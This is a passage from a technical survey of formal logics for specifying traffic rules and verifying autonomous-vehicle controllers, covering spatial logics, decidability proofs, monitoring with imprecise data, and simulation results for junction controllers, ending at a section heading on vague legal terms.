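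G((at(c, e) ∧ at(d, f) ∧ wait(c) = wait(d) ∧ right_of(e, f)) → (at(d, f) U in(c, j)))

Suppose car c is at entrance e of junction j and car d is at entrance f. If they have waited equally long and e is to the right of f, d must stay at its entrance until c is in the junction.

The printed definitions include the entrances in the junction. Car c is therefore "in the junction" while it is still waiting, so the "until" is satisfied at once and d may go first. Defining *in* to exclude the entrances fixes this but reveals a gap in the rule when four cars arrive at a crossroads simultaneously. Each car may not enter before the car on its right, and "until" requires that the car on the right does enter. All four formulas can be satisfied only if all four cars enter at the same instant.

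### Rules as pictures

Bozga and Sifakis describe a scenario as a sequence of scenes, each with one formula for the map, one for the traffic and one that places the traffic on the map. In their example, the ego car drives at 100 km/h, and another car is 100 metres behind it in the left lane, driving at 110 km/h. In the next scene, the other car is in the ego car's lane, 20 metres ahead.

Traffic Sequence Charts are a visual language for drawing such scenes. The language has a formal meaning, so a computer can use a drawing as a specification. Bozga and Sifakis mention a language of this kind, inspired by the charts software engineers use to show the order of messages between programs, and list specifying and testing autonomous vehicles among its uses. A traffic lawyer could check a drawing more easily than a formula with nested operators. But any drawing shows a particular gap between two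 cars and an empty patch of road beside them. The language needs conventions for whether the size of the gap matters and whether the patch must be empty, and the lawyer has to know them.

### One rule in five models

Take the rule that a driver on a side road must give way to traffic on the main road. In TSL, let x be the point where the two routes cross. The rule becomes

G(lonpr(side, x, cover) → lonpr(main, x, ahead))

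where lonpr gives the relation of a car to a point. The car from the side road may occupy x only after the car on the main road has passed it. Suppose the main-road car drives at 15 metres per second, and the other needs four seconds to cross. If the main-road car is 30 metres away, it arrives after two seconds and the rule is right to make the other wait. If it is 300 metres away, it arrives after 20 seconds, and any driver would go. TSL cannot distinguish the two situations, so the formula forbids both.

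HSTL can count cells. If the main-road car comes from the left and the side-road car approaches from below,

G @side (Front (junction ∧ (Left main ∨ Left Left main)) → ↓p N @side p)

keeps the side-road car in its cell while the other is one or two cells from the junction. A car three cells away does not count, even if it is speeding.

| Model | What it keeps of the give-way rule | What it loses |
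|---|---|---|
| Reserved space | positions, braking distances, announced plans | approaching drivers who announce nothing |
| Measured trajectories | positions, speeds, the time between two cars at the conflict area | any future that nobody has recorded or predicted |
| TSL | which car passes first | distance, speed and waiting time |
| HSTL | order, and distance in cells | positions within a cell, events between steps |
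| Bozga and Sifakis | positions, speeds, waiting times, the shape of the junction | a finite list of behaviours to search |

The detail that TSL leaves out matters less for generating tests than for judging drivers. Wang and colleagues show how to translate each scenario into OpenSCENARIO, a standard language for driving simulators. Where TSL has only "behind", the translated file has a distance *s* with the condition *s* > 0, and the simulator can try many values of *s*. The scenario in which the side-road car goes first then becomes many runs, with the main-road car 30 metres away in some and 300 metres away in others. A monitor with a trajectory formula can check for each run whether the driver was allowed to go.

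## Which questions about traffic formulas can a machine decide?

Models based on grids or relative positions leave out distance and speed so that a program can search them completely. Whether this simplification is necessary depends on the question. A question is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the right answer. Even with exact positions, it is decidable whether the cars in a recording obeyed a rule. However, it is not decidable in general whether a set of rules contains a conflict, at least if the rules may refer to any number of cars and to exact distances.

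### A computer laid out along a motorway

Linker and Hilscher proved that satisfiability is undecidable for MLSL with length measurement, so no algorithm can decide for every formula whether some traffic snapshot satisfies it.

The proof uses two-counter machines, which are simple computers with a finite list of states and two counters that hold whole numbers. Each instruction either adds one to a counter or subtracts one if the counter is above zero, and then moves the machine to another state. For a subtraction, the next state can depend on whether the counter was already zero. No algorithm can determine for every two-counter machine whether it ever reaches its final state.

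For each machine, Linker and Hilscher construct an MLSL formula that is satisfiable exactly if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm for satisfiability would therefore also decide whether each machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can do that for all machines.

The formula describes traffic at a single instant, and position along the road represents the machine's time. Each step of the computation occupies a stretch of road of fixed length, with the next step directly ahead. The lane number represents the machine's state. Each stretch has five equal parts: a marker (a claim, a reservation and another claim), the first counter, a claim as a divider, the second counter, and a final claim. If a counter's value is three, its part of the stretch contains three reservations with free space around them.

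Suppose each part is 30 metres long, so a step takes up 150 metres. In state 0, the machine adds one to the first counter and moves to state 1. In state 1, if the first counter is above zero, the machine subtracts one from it and stays in state 1. Otherwise, it moves to the final state 2.

| Stretch of road | Lane | First counter | Second counter | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 150 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | adds one, moves to state 1 |
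| 150 to 300 m | 1 | 1 | 0 | subtracts one, stays in state 1 |
| 300 to 450 m | 1 | 0 | 0 | finds zero, moves to state 2 |
| 450 to 600 m | 2 | 0 | 0 | none, the machine has finished |

In the second row, the marker fills lane 1 from 150 to 180. The reservation from 190 to 200, with free space on either side, represents the first counter's value of 1. Claims fill the lane from 210 to 240 and from 270 to 300, and the second counter between them is empty.

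The formula joins several requirements with "and". One fixes the contents of the first 150 metres, and another makes the markers and dividers recur every 150 metres. Each instruction of the machine adds further requirements. For "add one", every reservation in the counter must reappear exactly 150 metres further on, in the lane of the new state, with one more reservation behind the last. The final requirement is that a claim appears somewhere on the lane of the final state. Only the steps of the computation may contain claims, so such a claim shows that the machine has reached that state.

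MLSL has no symbols for counters or dividers, so the encoding represents them with reservations, claims and free space. A car reserves only one continuous stretch of a lane, so each additional reservation needs another car. The short run in the table uses 21 cars. A counter value of one million requires a million reservations within 30 metres, which the model permits because a car may be arbitrarily short. This encoding would fail if cars had a minimum length, but another might still work.

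Linker and Hilscher point out that the proof could represent the state by the number of reservations in the marker instead of by the lanes. Satisfiability is therefore undecidable even for formulas that measure lengths on a single visible lane.

### What the theorem does not rule out

The undecidability theorem shows only that no program can decide every formula. The formula for a safe gap at a junction has a few chops and doesn't resemble the formulas that encode a two-counter machine. A program could conceivably settle every question about the formulas in a highway code and fail only on formulas that nobody would write as a traffic rule.

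People can still prove things in the logic. Linker and Hilscher gave a proof system for an extended version of MLSL and showed that everything it derives is true. The system has to restrict some steps that look harmless. For example, if a cut between lanes divides a view into two parts that each have length x, the whole view also has length x, whatever number x is. The same step fails if x is replaced by "the number of lanes in the view". If a view has two lanes and is one metre long, each part has one lane and is one metre long, so length equals number of lanes in both parts but not in the whole view. The proof system therefore allows the replacement only if the cut leaves the value of the new term unchanged.

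The theorem is about finding traffic that satisfies a formula. Checking a formula against a given description of traffic is much easier.

### Limiting the formula to named cars

An autonomous car can collect data on only a finite number of other cars in real time. Starting from this limit, Fränzle, Hansen and Ody proved in *No Need Knowing Numerous Neighbours* (2015) that it is decidable whether a sample of a given size is enough to safely determine the truth of an MLSL formula. For formulas where it is enough, they also gave a procedure for computing the truth value from the sample.

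This work led to MLSL with scopes, which adds formulas of the form cs: φ, where cs is a finite set of cars. Inside φ, "there is a car" means "there is a car in cs", and "free" means "free of the cars in cs". With this restriction, satisfiability is decidable because a program can translate the formula into a statement about numbers.

Take the collision formula ∃c: c ≠ ego ∧ ⟨re(ego) ∧ re(c)⟩ with E as the ego car and F and G as the only other cars in the scope. The quantifier turns into an "or": E's reservation overlaps F's or it overlaps G's. For G, the program looks for a lane that both cars reserve and for two positions r and t between which both reservations extend. If e and g are the lengths of the two envelopes, the condition on positions is

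∃r, t: r < t ∧ pos(E) ≤ r ∧ t ≤ pos(E) + e ∧ pos(G) ≤ r ∧ t ≤ pos(G) + g

Such positions exist exactly if

pos(E) < pos(G) + g and pos(G) < pos(E) + e

The unknowns r and t have disappeared. In the motorway example, E's envelope ran from 100 to 130 and G's from 125 to 165, so they overlap, because 100 is less than 165 and 125 is less than 130. In a longer formula, each chop along the road adds one unknown position, and the algorithm removes the unknowns one by one. To check satisfiability, it treats the cars' positions and lengths as unknowns too.

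With a finite scope, the formula can no longer encode runs of the two-counter machine beyond a certain length, because each step of the computation needs at least one more car for the reservation in the marker.

The drawback is that cars outside the scope have no effect on whether the formula is true. If the scope contains only E, F and G, lane 2 counts as free even where car D is approaching from behind. Likewise, a search for conflicting rules with three cars in the scope can rule out conflicts only among three cars.

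### Monitoring with imprecise positions

A recording contains finitely many cars, so a monitor can use all of them as the scope. Ody (2017) used this in *Monitoring of Traffic Manoeuvres with Imprecise Information* to check whether an MLSL formula is true at every instant of a recorded run. Ody's procedure accepts any MLSL formula, unlike Rizaldi's monitor for overtaking, which computes a fixed set of predicates.

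The input is an initial traffic snapshot and a list of time-stamped events, such as "E reserves lane 2 at 1.1 seconds". Between events every car has constant acceleration, so its position at time t is a polynomial in t. The procedure translates the formula as before, but replaces fixed positions with these polynomials and puts "for every t in the recording" in front. The result contains squares, so it needs multiplication as well as addition. In 1951 Alfred Tarski published an algorithm that decides every statement of this kind about real numbers, addition and multiplication. The algorithm doesn't cover models that need sines or exponential functions.

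The procedure covers every instant t, so it cannot miss a violation between two samples, provided the cars moved as the polynomials predict.

Ody then allows for errors in the data. Let ε be the largest error in the times of claims and reservations, and δ the largest error in positions. A formula holds robustly if it is true in every run that differs from the recorded one by at most these amounts. Whether a formula holds robustly is also decidable.

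In Ody's example, ε is 0.1 seconds and δ is 1 metre. Car D is moving from lane 2 to lane 3 and gives up lane 2 after 1.0 seconds. Car E, behind it, reserves lane 2 after 1.1 seconds. Car C is further ahead on lane 2. In the recorded values, no two reservations ever overlap.

But D may have left lane 2 at 1.1 seconds and E may have reserved it at 1.0, so both could have held it for a tenth of a second. At 1.0 seconds, E's envelope ends at 33 metres and D's rear is at 34. If each figure is wrong by one metre, the envelope could end at 34 and D's rear could be at 33. The reservations would then overlap, so the run is not robustly safe. Timing errors or position errors alone would not have been enough to cause the overlap.

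The same errors produce another overlap, which Ody does not mention. If D stays in lane 2 until 1.1 seconds, its envelope then ends at 65.8 metres and C's rear is at 66.6 metres. The figures may be wrong by two metres, which is more than the 0.8-metre gap.

Both overlaps depend on how Ody calculates braking distances. He divides the square of the speed by the deceleration, which gives twice the distance that a car with constant deceleration needs to stop. With the usual formula, v²/(2b), E's envelope would end at 27 metres instead of 33 and D's at about 52 instead of 65.8, and the run would be robustly safe. The choice of formula doesn't affect decidability, because both are polynomials.

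Ody still assumes exact times for changes of acceleration, because even a small error in them would cause a growing error in position. Two actions by the same car must be more than 2ε apart, although actions by different cars may swap order, as those of D and E do. He also states without proof that the translations match the logic, which his decidability theorems depend on.

Many safety formulas, including the one that forbids overlapping reservations, can be checked for violations just by determining whether certain numbers exist. According to Ody, existing solvers handle such questions significantly faster.

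### Adding deadlines

Ody's procedure covers formulas that must be true at every instant. Timed Multi-Lane Spatial Logic (TMLSL) also allows deadlines. It takes formulas of MLSL with scopes as basic statements and combines them with the operators of state-clock logic. Besides "until" and "since", that logic has ▷ for the time until a formula is next true and ◁ for the time since it was last true. The talk *Space and Time for Traffic Manoeuvres* gives this example:

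⟨pc(ego)⟩ → ▷<2 ¬⟨pc(ego)⟩

If the ego car has a potential collision, the potential collision must end in less than two time units.

State-clock logic is decidable, and so is MLSL with scopes. Their combination, TMLSL, is harder to decide because an algorithm for state-clock logic treats the basic statements as unrelated. It may produce a sequence in which the gap between two cars shrinks from 21 metres to 15 in a hundredth of a second. A program for TMLSL must therefore also check whether cars can follow the sequence within their speed and acceleration limits.

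The program could try to realise the sequence with one change of acceleration, then with two, then with three, and so on. If the specification can be fulfilled, the program will eventually find a solution and stop. If it can't, the program may run forever, because it has no rule for when to stop adding changes. TMLSL is therefore at least semi-decidable.

*Enforcing Timing Properties in Motorway Traffic* proposes a rule for when to stop searching for a solution. Its algorithm takes a finite sequence of required distances and adds changes of acceleration one at a time. After each one, it computes how far into the sequence the cars can get, and which distances and speeds they can reach at the end. When another change no longer improves any of these, the algorithm stops adding changes and checks whether a solution exists. The proof is only a sketch, and it doesn't rule out that the values keep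 improving by ever smaller amounts, in which case the algorithm would not stop. The paper leaves open whether TMLSL is decidable over infinite runs.

The paper uses two cars on one lane to show why a car may need to set its acceleration more than once. Car B drives ahead of car A with a gap of 21. Both have a speed of 4, and B keeps its speed. A may accelerate by up to 5, brake by up to 10 and reach a speed of at most 13. Under the specification, when the gap is 21, it must next be 15 after exactly 5 time units. According to the paper, A cannot achieve this if it sets its acceleration only once, but can if it accelerates at 0.75 for 4 time units and then brakes at 6.

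This is incorrect. A has to gain 6 units of distance on B in 5 units of time. At constant acceleration a, it gains ½ · a · 25, so a must be 0.48. A's speed then rises to only 6.4, well within the limit.

| Time | Gap with constant 0.48 | Gap with 0.75, then −6 | Gap with 0.96, −0.96, then 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 4 | 17.16 | 15 | 15.48 |
| 4.5 | 16.14 | 14.25 | 15.12 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

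The published solution reaches a gap of 15 at time 4, one unit too early, and again at time 5. Since ▷ refers to the next time the gap is 15, this solution violates the specification. Constant acceleration satisfies it.

The table, like the example, assumes envelopes of fixed length. If A's envelope grows with its speed and A brakes with a deceleration of 10, a constant acceleration of 0.4 works. A then gains 5 units of distance, and its braking distance grows from 0.8 to 1.8.

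The general point still holds under a slightly stricter specification, as in one of the paper's sample sequences, where the gap stays at 15 from time 5 to time 7. A must then arrive at exactly B's speed, which takes at least three settings of the acceleration, as in the last column. With constant acceleration, A would still be closing in on B at a speed of 2.4.

The algorithm is part of a scheme in which cars coordinate through a roadside unit. Each car sends the unit the sequences that would satisfy its own specification. The unit searches the combinations of these sequences for one that the cars can drive, then tells each car when to accelerate or brake. Five cars with ten sequences each produce 100,000 combinations. Each car derives its sequences from an automaton that can be exponentially larger than another automaton, which can itself be exponentially larger than the specification. The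 paper suggests checking combinations in parallel but reports no implementation.

### Proofs in Isabelle/HOL

A proof assistant can be used even when a logic is undecidable, because a person finds the proof. Linker embedded the motorway model and an extension of MLSL in Isabelle/HOL and proved the safety theorem in about 200 lines. The theorem holds for an infinite number of cars and any fixed number of lanes. Isabelle found some of the supporting proofs almost unaided, for example that "somewhere" distributes over "or".

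The extended logic has an operator @c, which evaluates a formula from the perspective of car c. Under perfect knowledge, changing perspective does not affect safety. If cars perceive only each other's lengths, the original theorem is still provable in Isabelle, but it now establishes only that traffic which looks safe to one car will keep looking safe to that car. Linker proved that this is not enough for safety by constructing a counterexample like the one with E and the fast car D on the motorway.

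Linker therefore strengthened the conditions so that a car may reserve a lane only if neither it nor the other car perceives a potential collision. In practice, this requires the cars to communicate. Linker also redefined safety so that every car must be safe from its own perspective, and proved in Isabelle that safety in this sense is preserved.

The proof files, published as Linker's *Hybrid Multi-Lane Spatial Logic* (2017), are public. Their model does not tie a car's braking distance to its speed. Whenever any car changes how it drives, all braking distances may take new positive values. This covers more behaviour than real cars show, so the theorem doesn't depend on a particular braking formula. The theorem still assumes a distance controller that keeps reservations apart as the cars drive.

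Linker notes that the safety theorem also holds on a motorway where no car moves. He left it to future work to prove that cars make progress.

### Liveness and fairness in UPPAAL

Schwammberger used UPPAAL to check progress automatically, but only for three cars at equal speed on four lanes. UPPAAL cannot evaluate MLSL formulas, so she replaced the potential-collision check with a short function that compares lanes and positions. Because the cars all drive at the same speed, rear-end collisions are impossible and the model needs no distance controller. The check therefore tests the order of claims, withdrawals and reservations, but hardly any geometry.

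| Property | Cars | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The system never gets stuck | 3 | 48 to 49 seconds |
| No collision | 3 | under 4 seconds |
| Every car eventually changes lanes | 3 | under 2.7 seconds |
| Every car eventually changes lanes | 4 | 1,025 seconds |
| Every car eventually changes lanes | 5 | unfinished after one day |

The last three rows refer to the controller with the added waiting times. Each additional lane added about 50 milliseconds, and Schwammberger tried up to 16. Each additional car added far more time because it brings two automata and a clock. The fourth car multiplied the time by about 380. If the fifth did the same, the check would take four and a half days. In the platoon test on a grid, each additional car only quadrupled the time.

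These checks cover liveness but not fairness, which would also limit how much more often one car succeeds than another. To make the controller fair, Schwammberger suggested that once a car has had priority often enough, it should let the other go first, or that the model should include a value that rises with repeated failed claims. The second idea resembles the priorities that Bischopink and Schwammberger introduced for junctions, which rise as a car waits.

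### Deciding a real set of rules

A machine can still judge drivers with a model detailed enough for the task. For recorded traffic with finitely many cars and polynomial motion, the remaining questions are how fast the check runs and whether the data are good enough. The dispute over rich and simple models is therefore mainly about searching for conflicts before anyone drives.

To settle it for a practical rule set, such as the fourteen junction rules of the British Highway Code, researchers would need to know how many cars a conflict can require. If they could prove that any conflict among these rules already arises with at most *n* cars, a search with *n* cars in the scope would be complete, and the undecidability theorem would not matter for this rule set.

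The wording of a rule doesn't reliably show how large *n* must be. The priority-to-the-right rule at all-way stops mentions two cars but fails only when four arrive at once, so a search with three cars would have missed the problem.

The translation into arithmetic would also have to cover junctions. This seems feasible because a virtual lane is a finite list of segments with known lengths, but *Enforcing Timing Properties in Motorway Traffic* lists extending TMLSL to urban roads as future work.

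Finally, somebody would have to run the search and time it, because neither Ody nor the TMLSL paper reports running times, and UPPAAL's limit of four cars comes from a different method. If a solver could check the junction rules for five or six cars overnight, a ministry would have little reason to give up exact distances. Otherwise, a grid would be the better tool for finding conflicts, and an engineer could then check in the detailed model whether real distances and speeds allow each one.

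## Does a proof about the abstract model hold for a real vehicle?

A proof assistant can confirm that the motorway theorem follows from its assumptions, but it can't test whether a car on a wet road meets them. The spatial proofs assume that every car has a distance controller that never fails and uses the same lane-change or crossing controller as every other car. They also assume that reservations take effect at once, messages arrive, each car has access to the others' envelopes, and the modelled road network matches the real road. Several of the models' inventors have since tried to replace these assumptions with ones a real car can meet.

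### From reservations to sensor readings

Olderog, Ravn and Wisniewski, in *Linking Discrete and Continuous Models, Applied to Traffic Manoeuvrers*, connect the motorway model to a second model in which differential equations describe the cars' motion. They replace each formula in a controller with a comparison of sensor readings and show that the comparison implies the formula. They call such an implication a linking predicate. With shorter names, the one for keeping a distance is

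d < d₁ ⇒ ¬∃c: c ≠ ego ∧ ahead(c, ego) ∧ ⟨re(ego) ∧ re(c)⟩

Here d is the distance the ego car needs to stop from its current speed, and d₁ is the gap its front sensor measures. Car E, travelling at 20 metres per second, needs 25 metres to stop. If its sensor measures a gap of 30 metres, E's reservation ends before the rear of the car ahead. Each car only needs to measure the gap in front of it, because for any two cars in a lane, the one behind can check the distance between them.

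For a lane change, the condition becomes

d < d_t ∧ d_max < d_b ∧ ¬blink

The gaps to the next cars ahead and behind on the target lane are d_t and d_b, d_max is the longest braking distance of any car, and *blink* is true if a car two lanes away is signalling towards the same lane. Because the condition uses d_max, E doesn't need to know the braking distance of the car behind. If the fastest cars drive at 130 km/h and brake at 8 metres per second squared, d_max is about 81 metres. The fast car D, whose front bumper was 35 metres behind E, makes the condition false, so E stays in its lane. E would also stay if the car behind were a slow lorry that could stop within 20 metres. The condition implies that a lane change is safe, but it also rules out some safe lane changes.

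The steering part of the same work needs more room than this condition provides, because the gaps ahead must exceed the braking distance plus the distance E covers while changing lanes. If the change takes four seconds at 20 metres per second, the gaps must exceed 105 metres, whereas the condition accepts 26. Either the condition must require the larger gap or the distance controller must slow E down during the lane change. Olderog and colleagues expect difficulties of this kind and think many real projects fail at this interface between software engineers and control engineers.

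### Full throttle or full brakes

Olderog and colleagues also construct the distance controller that the motorway theorem takes for granted. It switches between full throttle and full brakes. Let v be the ego car's speed, z the speed of the car ahead and x the gap between them. The controller accelerates as long as the car is below its chosen speed and

z − v + k(x − d) ≥ 0

where k is a positive constant and d is now the stopping distance from the speed limit. Otherwise it brakes. Olderog and colleagues state that a car which starts with a gap of at least d never hits the car ahead, whatever speeds up to the limit that car chooses.

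As printed, this is true of the first emergency stop but not always of the second. Suppose the speed limit is 30 metres per second, braking is 8 metres per second squared, k is 0.1 per second and there is no air resistance, so d is 56.25 metres. The ego car is driving at 28 metres per second, 57 metres behind a car that stops dead. It brakes to a halt 8 metres behind that car. The car ahead then pulls away at 3 metres per second squared, and the ego car, which can manage 4, follows. When the car ahead is back at 28 metres per second, the ego car is doing 26 and is 36 metres behind, but it needs 42 metres to stop. If the car ahead stops dead again, they collide. Even before the second stop, the ego car's reservation overlaps the car ahead, contrary to the motorway theorem.

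The proof wrongly assumes that a growing gap is at least as large as it was at the start. Also requiring the ego car to accelerate only while the gap exceeds its current stopping distance would repair the proof. Once the two are equal, full braking shortens the stopping distance at least as fast as the gap shrinks.

The example also can't occur if the ego car can always brake harder than the car ahead ever does. Olderog and colleagues assume this for a further result, that the gap settles at d. But two cars with identical brakes don't satisfy the assumption if both use this controller, because it makes the car in front brake at full strength. The safe-distance formula for measured trajectories relies on the opposite assumption, that the car ahead has the stronger brakes.

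Even a correct controller needs correct brake data. If the road is wet and E can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres to stop instead of 25. A program that still uses the dry-road figure will reserve too little space, so cars can be too close without their reservations overlapping.

### Drivers who don't follow the protocol

Olderog and colleagues want a smart car to drive among ordinary ones without exchanging messages, but their theorem requires every car to have both controllers or a driver who follows the protocol by hand. If a driver two lanes away changes lanes without signalling, *blink* is false and E may move into the same space at the same time.

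Bochmann and colleagues divide a car's software into a velocity controller, a steering controller and a lane controller, and give each one a contract that lists what it may assume and what it must guarantee. The velocity controller must guarantee that the gap ahead stays longer than the stopping distance. It may assume that nothing ahead drives towards it and that no lane change leaves it with too short a gap. The lane controllers of all the other cars must guarantee the second assumption. If a human driver cuts in and leaves too short a gap, that assumption fails, and the guarantee for the car behind no longer holds, even if its own controllers work correctly.

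The German motorway rule, as formalised for measured trajectories, gives a driver three seconds to restore the gap after somebody cuts in. The spatial proof has no comparable recovery period. It covers only traffic in which reservations never overlap, so it doesn't establish how cars get back to safety after an overlap.

### Two cars reserving at the same instant

Bochmann and colleagues, who let cars act simultaneously, didn't design their lane controller by hand but derived it from a description of everything the cars could do. Take cars A and F on lanes 0 and 2, both of which want the same stretch of lane 1. The method has three steps:

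- List all combined states of the two cars.
- Mark the state in which both have reserved the stretch as a failure.
- Remove the failure state, every state from which an event outside the controller's influence leads to a removed state, and every dead end. Repeat until nothing more has to go.

The transitions that remain form the controller. Without claims, each car has two states, giving four combinations. If both cars can reserve at the same instant, one transition leads directly from the starting combination to the failure. Neither car can block this joint transition without giving up its own reservation, so the only safe controller never changes lanes.

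With claims, each car has three states, so two cars have nine combinations. The method now removes only the reservations a car would make while the other has claimed or reserved the same space. This gives the potential-collision check that Hilscher and colleagues had invented, which is good evidence that the check is no stricter than it has to be, at least for two cars.

### Asking before entering a junction

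On a motorway, E can allow for the worst case behind it. At a junction, fast cars may be approaching on three other roads, and their envelopes may already reach the crossing segments E needs. In 2017, Schwammberger designed a crossing controller for cars that can perceive the size of other cars but not their braking distance. E's multi-view of the junction pairs its own road with each of the others. The cars exchange requests and answers but don't share their views.

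Suppose E comes from the west and wants to turn right. It claims c3, c2 and c1 and broadcasts its name with this list. Every car on the junction or approaching it is a potential helper and compares the list with its own segments. Car M, driving straight on from the east, has claimed c1 and c0, so it answers no. A car turning left from the south needs only c0 and answers yes. From then on, it also refuses any other car whose segments conflict with E's. E may enter only if every potential helper answers yes within a fixed time. If even one refuses or fails to answer, E withdraws its claim.

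Treating silence as a refusal protects E against lost replies, but it also prevents E from entering while a human driver, who never replies, is near the junction. A hidden car is more dangerous because E sends its request only if it perceives a potential helper. If a building hides the only other car, E reserves its segments without asking anybody.

As printed, the definition of the multi-view makes a formula true only if it is true in each of the single views. A lone car from the north appears in just one of them, so "there is a helper" and "there is no helper" are both false, and E would be stuck. Schwammberger also mentions a reading under which truth in one view is enough, and the search for helpers has to use that reading. The paper leaves the safety proof to future work and notes that the controller can deadlock.

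### The crossing controller in a simulator

In a bachelor thesis at Paderborn University, Artmann asked how the 2018 crossing controller could be turned into software and how much of its proven safety the software would keep. He used Veins, which couples the traffic simulator SUMO with a radio network simulator. The simulated cars drove at up to 50 km/h through 18 junction layouts, with two to eight lanes per road, and each car ran its controller every 0.1 seconds. SUMO's car-following program served as the distance controller, so the experiment didn't test the assumption about that controller.

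In the abstract model, all cars can consult a single traffic snapshot, which real cars don't have. Artmann gave each car its own list of claims and reservations that the car updated from four kinds of broadcast message: claim, reserve and a withdrawal for each. The controller then needed further changes.

- Two cars could block a junction for good by claiming and withdrawing in turn. Artmann made the claim and the collision check a single step.
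- He relaxed the condition that kept a car from reserving its route while it was still outside the junction.
- When messages arrived late, two cars could claim at almost the same time and both withdraw, again and again. He added time stamps and let the older claim win.
- When a withdrawal got lost, other cars waited for a vehicle that had long gone. He had them delete claims after 5 seconds and reservations after 7.5.

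None of the blockages contradicts the safety theorem, so Artmann concluded that an abstract controller needs a proof of progress as well. The last change also has a drawback, because a car that breaks down in the junction disappears from the other cars' lists after 7.5 seconds.

### What Artmann measured

With perfect communication, the theorem held in all 46,800 runs. No cars collided, and no two cars held conflicting reservations that could have led to a collision. Each car sent exactly three messages.

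Artmann then made one thing worse at a time. He counted a conflict whenever two cars had reserved overlapping routes and neither had yet cleared the other's. These are the results for 500 vehicles per hour and lane:

| What Artmann varied | Range without conflicts | Outside that range |
|---|---|---|
| Radio range | about 120 m or more | below about 20 m, hardly any coordination |
| Distance from road to corner buildings | just over 30 m or more | steepest rise when buildings almost touch the road |
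| Share of messages lost | none lost | very few collisions below 20%, more than 0.5 conflicts per car only from about 60% |
| Typical error in other cars' positions | up to about 1 m | more conflicts, but almost no collisions, and those only above 3 m |
| Delay in processing messages | up to 0.1 s | 0.29 conflicts per car at 0.5 s, 0.71 at 1 s |

Random message loss can cause a conflict between two cars only if the first car's claim and its reservation are both lost. If one message in ten is lost, the chance of losing both is one in a hundred.

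Buildings cause trouble mainly for the first cars to reach an empty junction. They reserve their routes some distance away, before they can make contact around the corner, and never check again. Later cars have to queue, and by the time they reach the front they have a clear line to the other roads. When Artmann combined buildings with a limited radio range and a loss of 0.5 per cent, moving the buildings back from 2 metres to 6 reduced conflicts from 0.76 to 0.18 per car, provided the radio range was long. With the shortest range, there were 2.22 conflicts per car wherever the buildings stood.

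The figures for delay bear out Bochmann and colleagues' condition that a car must hold its claim until the others have registered it. Artmann varied both the delay and the interval at which the controllers ran, again counting conflicts per car:

| Message delay | Controller runs every 0.1 s | Every 0.5 s | Every 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 s | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
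| 1 s | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.02 |

A claim lasts for at least one interval before it becomes a reservation. If this interval is at least as long as the delay, conflicts are rare because the claim then reaches the other car in time. But a longer interval makes the controller react more slowly, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in one second.

Artmann attributed most of the failures to his deliberately simple communication protocol, not to the abstract model. This is plausible, because Schwammberger's rule that a missing reply counts as a refusal would have made vehicles wait in many of the cases where they conflicted. Artmann also cites a junction controller by Kowshik, Caveney and Kumar with a safety proof that allows for noisy sensors and for late or lost messages. But that proof requires a known upper limit on the errors, and someone has to establish that limit on the road.

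### Maps, measurements and cells

The protocols at junctions also depend on a shared map. Schwammberger's helpers compare lists of crossing segments, and Artmann's cars broadcast the number of a route. If E has last month's map and M has today's, which renumbers or redivides the junction, the two lists may have no name in common even though the cars are heading for the same spot. M then answers yes. Describing the space in coordinates would avoid this particular error.

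Formulas about measured trajectories don't need other cars to cooperate, but measurement errors can change whether their predicates are true. Under the German safe-distance rule, two cars travelling at 30 metres per second must be at least 11.1 metres apart. If a sensor measures the front car's speed as 31 metres per second, the required gap drops to 8.2 metres, and a driver who breaks the rule by following at 10 metres appears to obey it. At this speed, an error of one metre per second has about the same effect as a position error of three metres.

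The stop-sign rule is more sensitive to map errors, because the car must stand for three seconds with the line less than one metre ahead. Suppose drivers stop half a metre before the line, in the middle of this range. If the map's stop lines are misplaced with a standard deviation of half a metre, about a third of these drivers will appear to have stopped in the wrong place.

Noise that changes from instant to instant is worse. With a standard deviation of 25 centimetres, each measurement has a 95 per cent chance of staying within the range, but the formula requires all of them to do so. At ten measurements per second, three seconds contain 31, and the chance that all are within the range is 24 per cent. At 25 per second, it is 3 per cent. The higher rate prevented the monitor from missing cars that jump across the line between two instants, but here the monitor would wrongly flag nearly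 every driver who waits just three seconds. Smoothing the data would help, as would Ody's method for imprecise positions.

In a grid model, a small position error has no effect if the car stays in the same cell, but near an edge it can shift the car by a whole cell. With 5-metre cells and position errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre, about one car in six ends up in the wrong cell. Even with perfect data, two cars in neighbouring cells may be almost touching or nearly 10 metres apart, so a proof that they never share a cell does little to show that they can stop in time.

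A linking predicate could make up for this. If every cell is at least as long as the longest safety envelope, and there is always an empty cell between two cars in a lane, their reservations can't overlap. For cars at 130 km/h, the cells would have to be about 86 metres long, and a lane could hold at most one car per 172 metres. Traffic Scenario Logic records only which car is ahead, so it contains even less information that a predicate could link to.

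### Counting the disagreements

An experiment could settle much of this. Several cars with the crossing controller and one with a human driver would cross a junction on a test site, to test the single rule that no car may enter a part of the junction that another still needs. For each crossing, one program would evaluate the rule in the abstract model, using only what the cars perceived and broadcast. A second program would evaluate it from an independent record of the space each car occupied, such as drone footage.

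| | Rule obeyed on the ground | Rule broken on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Rule obeyed in the model | agreement | dangerous disagreement |
| Rule broken in the model | needless alarm | agreement |

Engineers could also run the same recordings through a trajectory formula and a grid, which would give two counts of disagreements for each kind of model. If the cars also logged their contracts, as Bochmann and colleagues define them, engineers could find out which assumption failed first in each case. Such tests with real cars are feasible. Artmann describes work by Hafner and colleagues, who equipped two test vehicles with a system that brakes or accelerates to prevent a collision. The system worked on the road, and they later repeated the trial with a version that allowed for inaccurate sensors and delayed messages.

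A thousand crossings without a dangerous disagreement would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about three in a thousand. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million such crossings. The testers would therefore have to provoke the rare cases on purpose, with a wet surface, a blocked radio, a driver who doesn't signal and a map that is a month out of date.

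## Can a formula say what the law says?

Even if a model matched the road exactly, the formula could express the wrong rule. In Queensland, Australia, rule 140 forbids drivers to overtake unless they have a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. A program given the position and speed of every car cannot apply this rule until somebody decides how far a clear view must extend and what counts as safe.

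### Numbers for vague words

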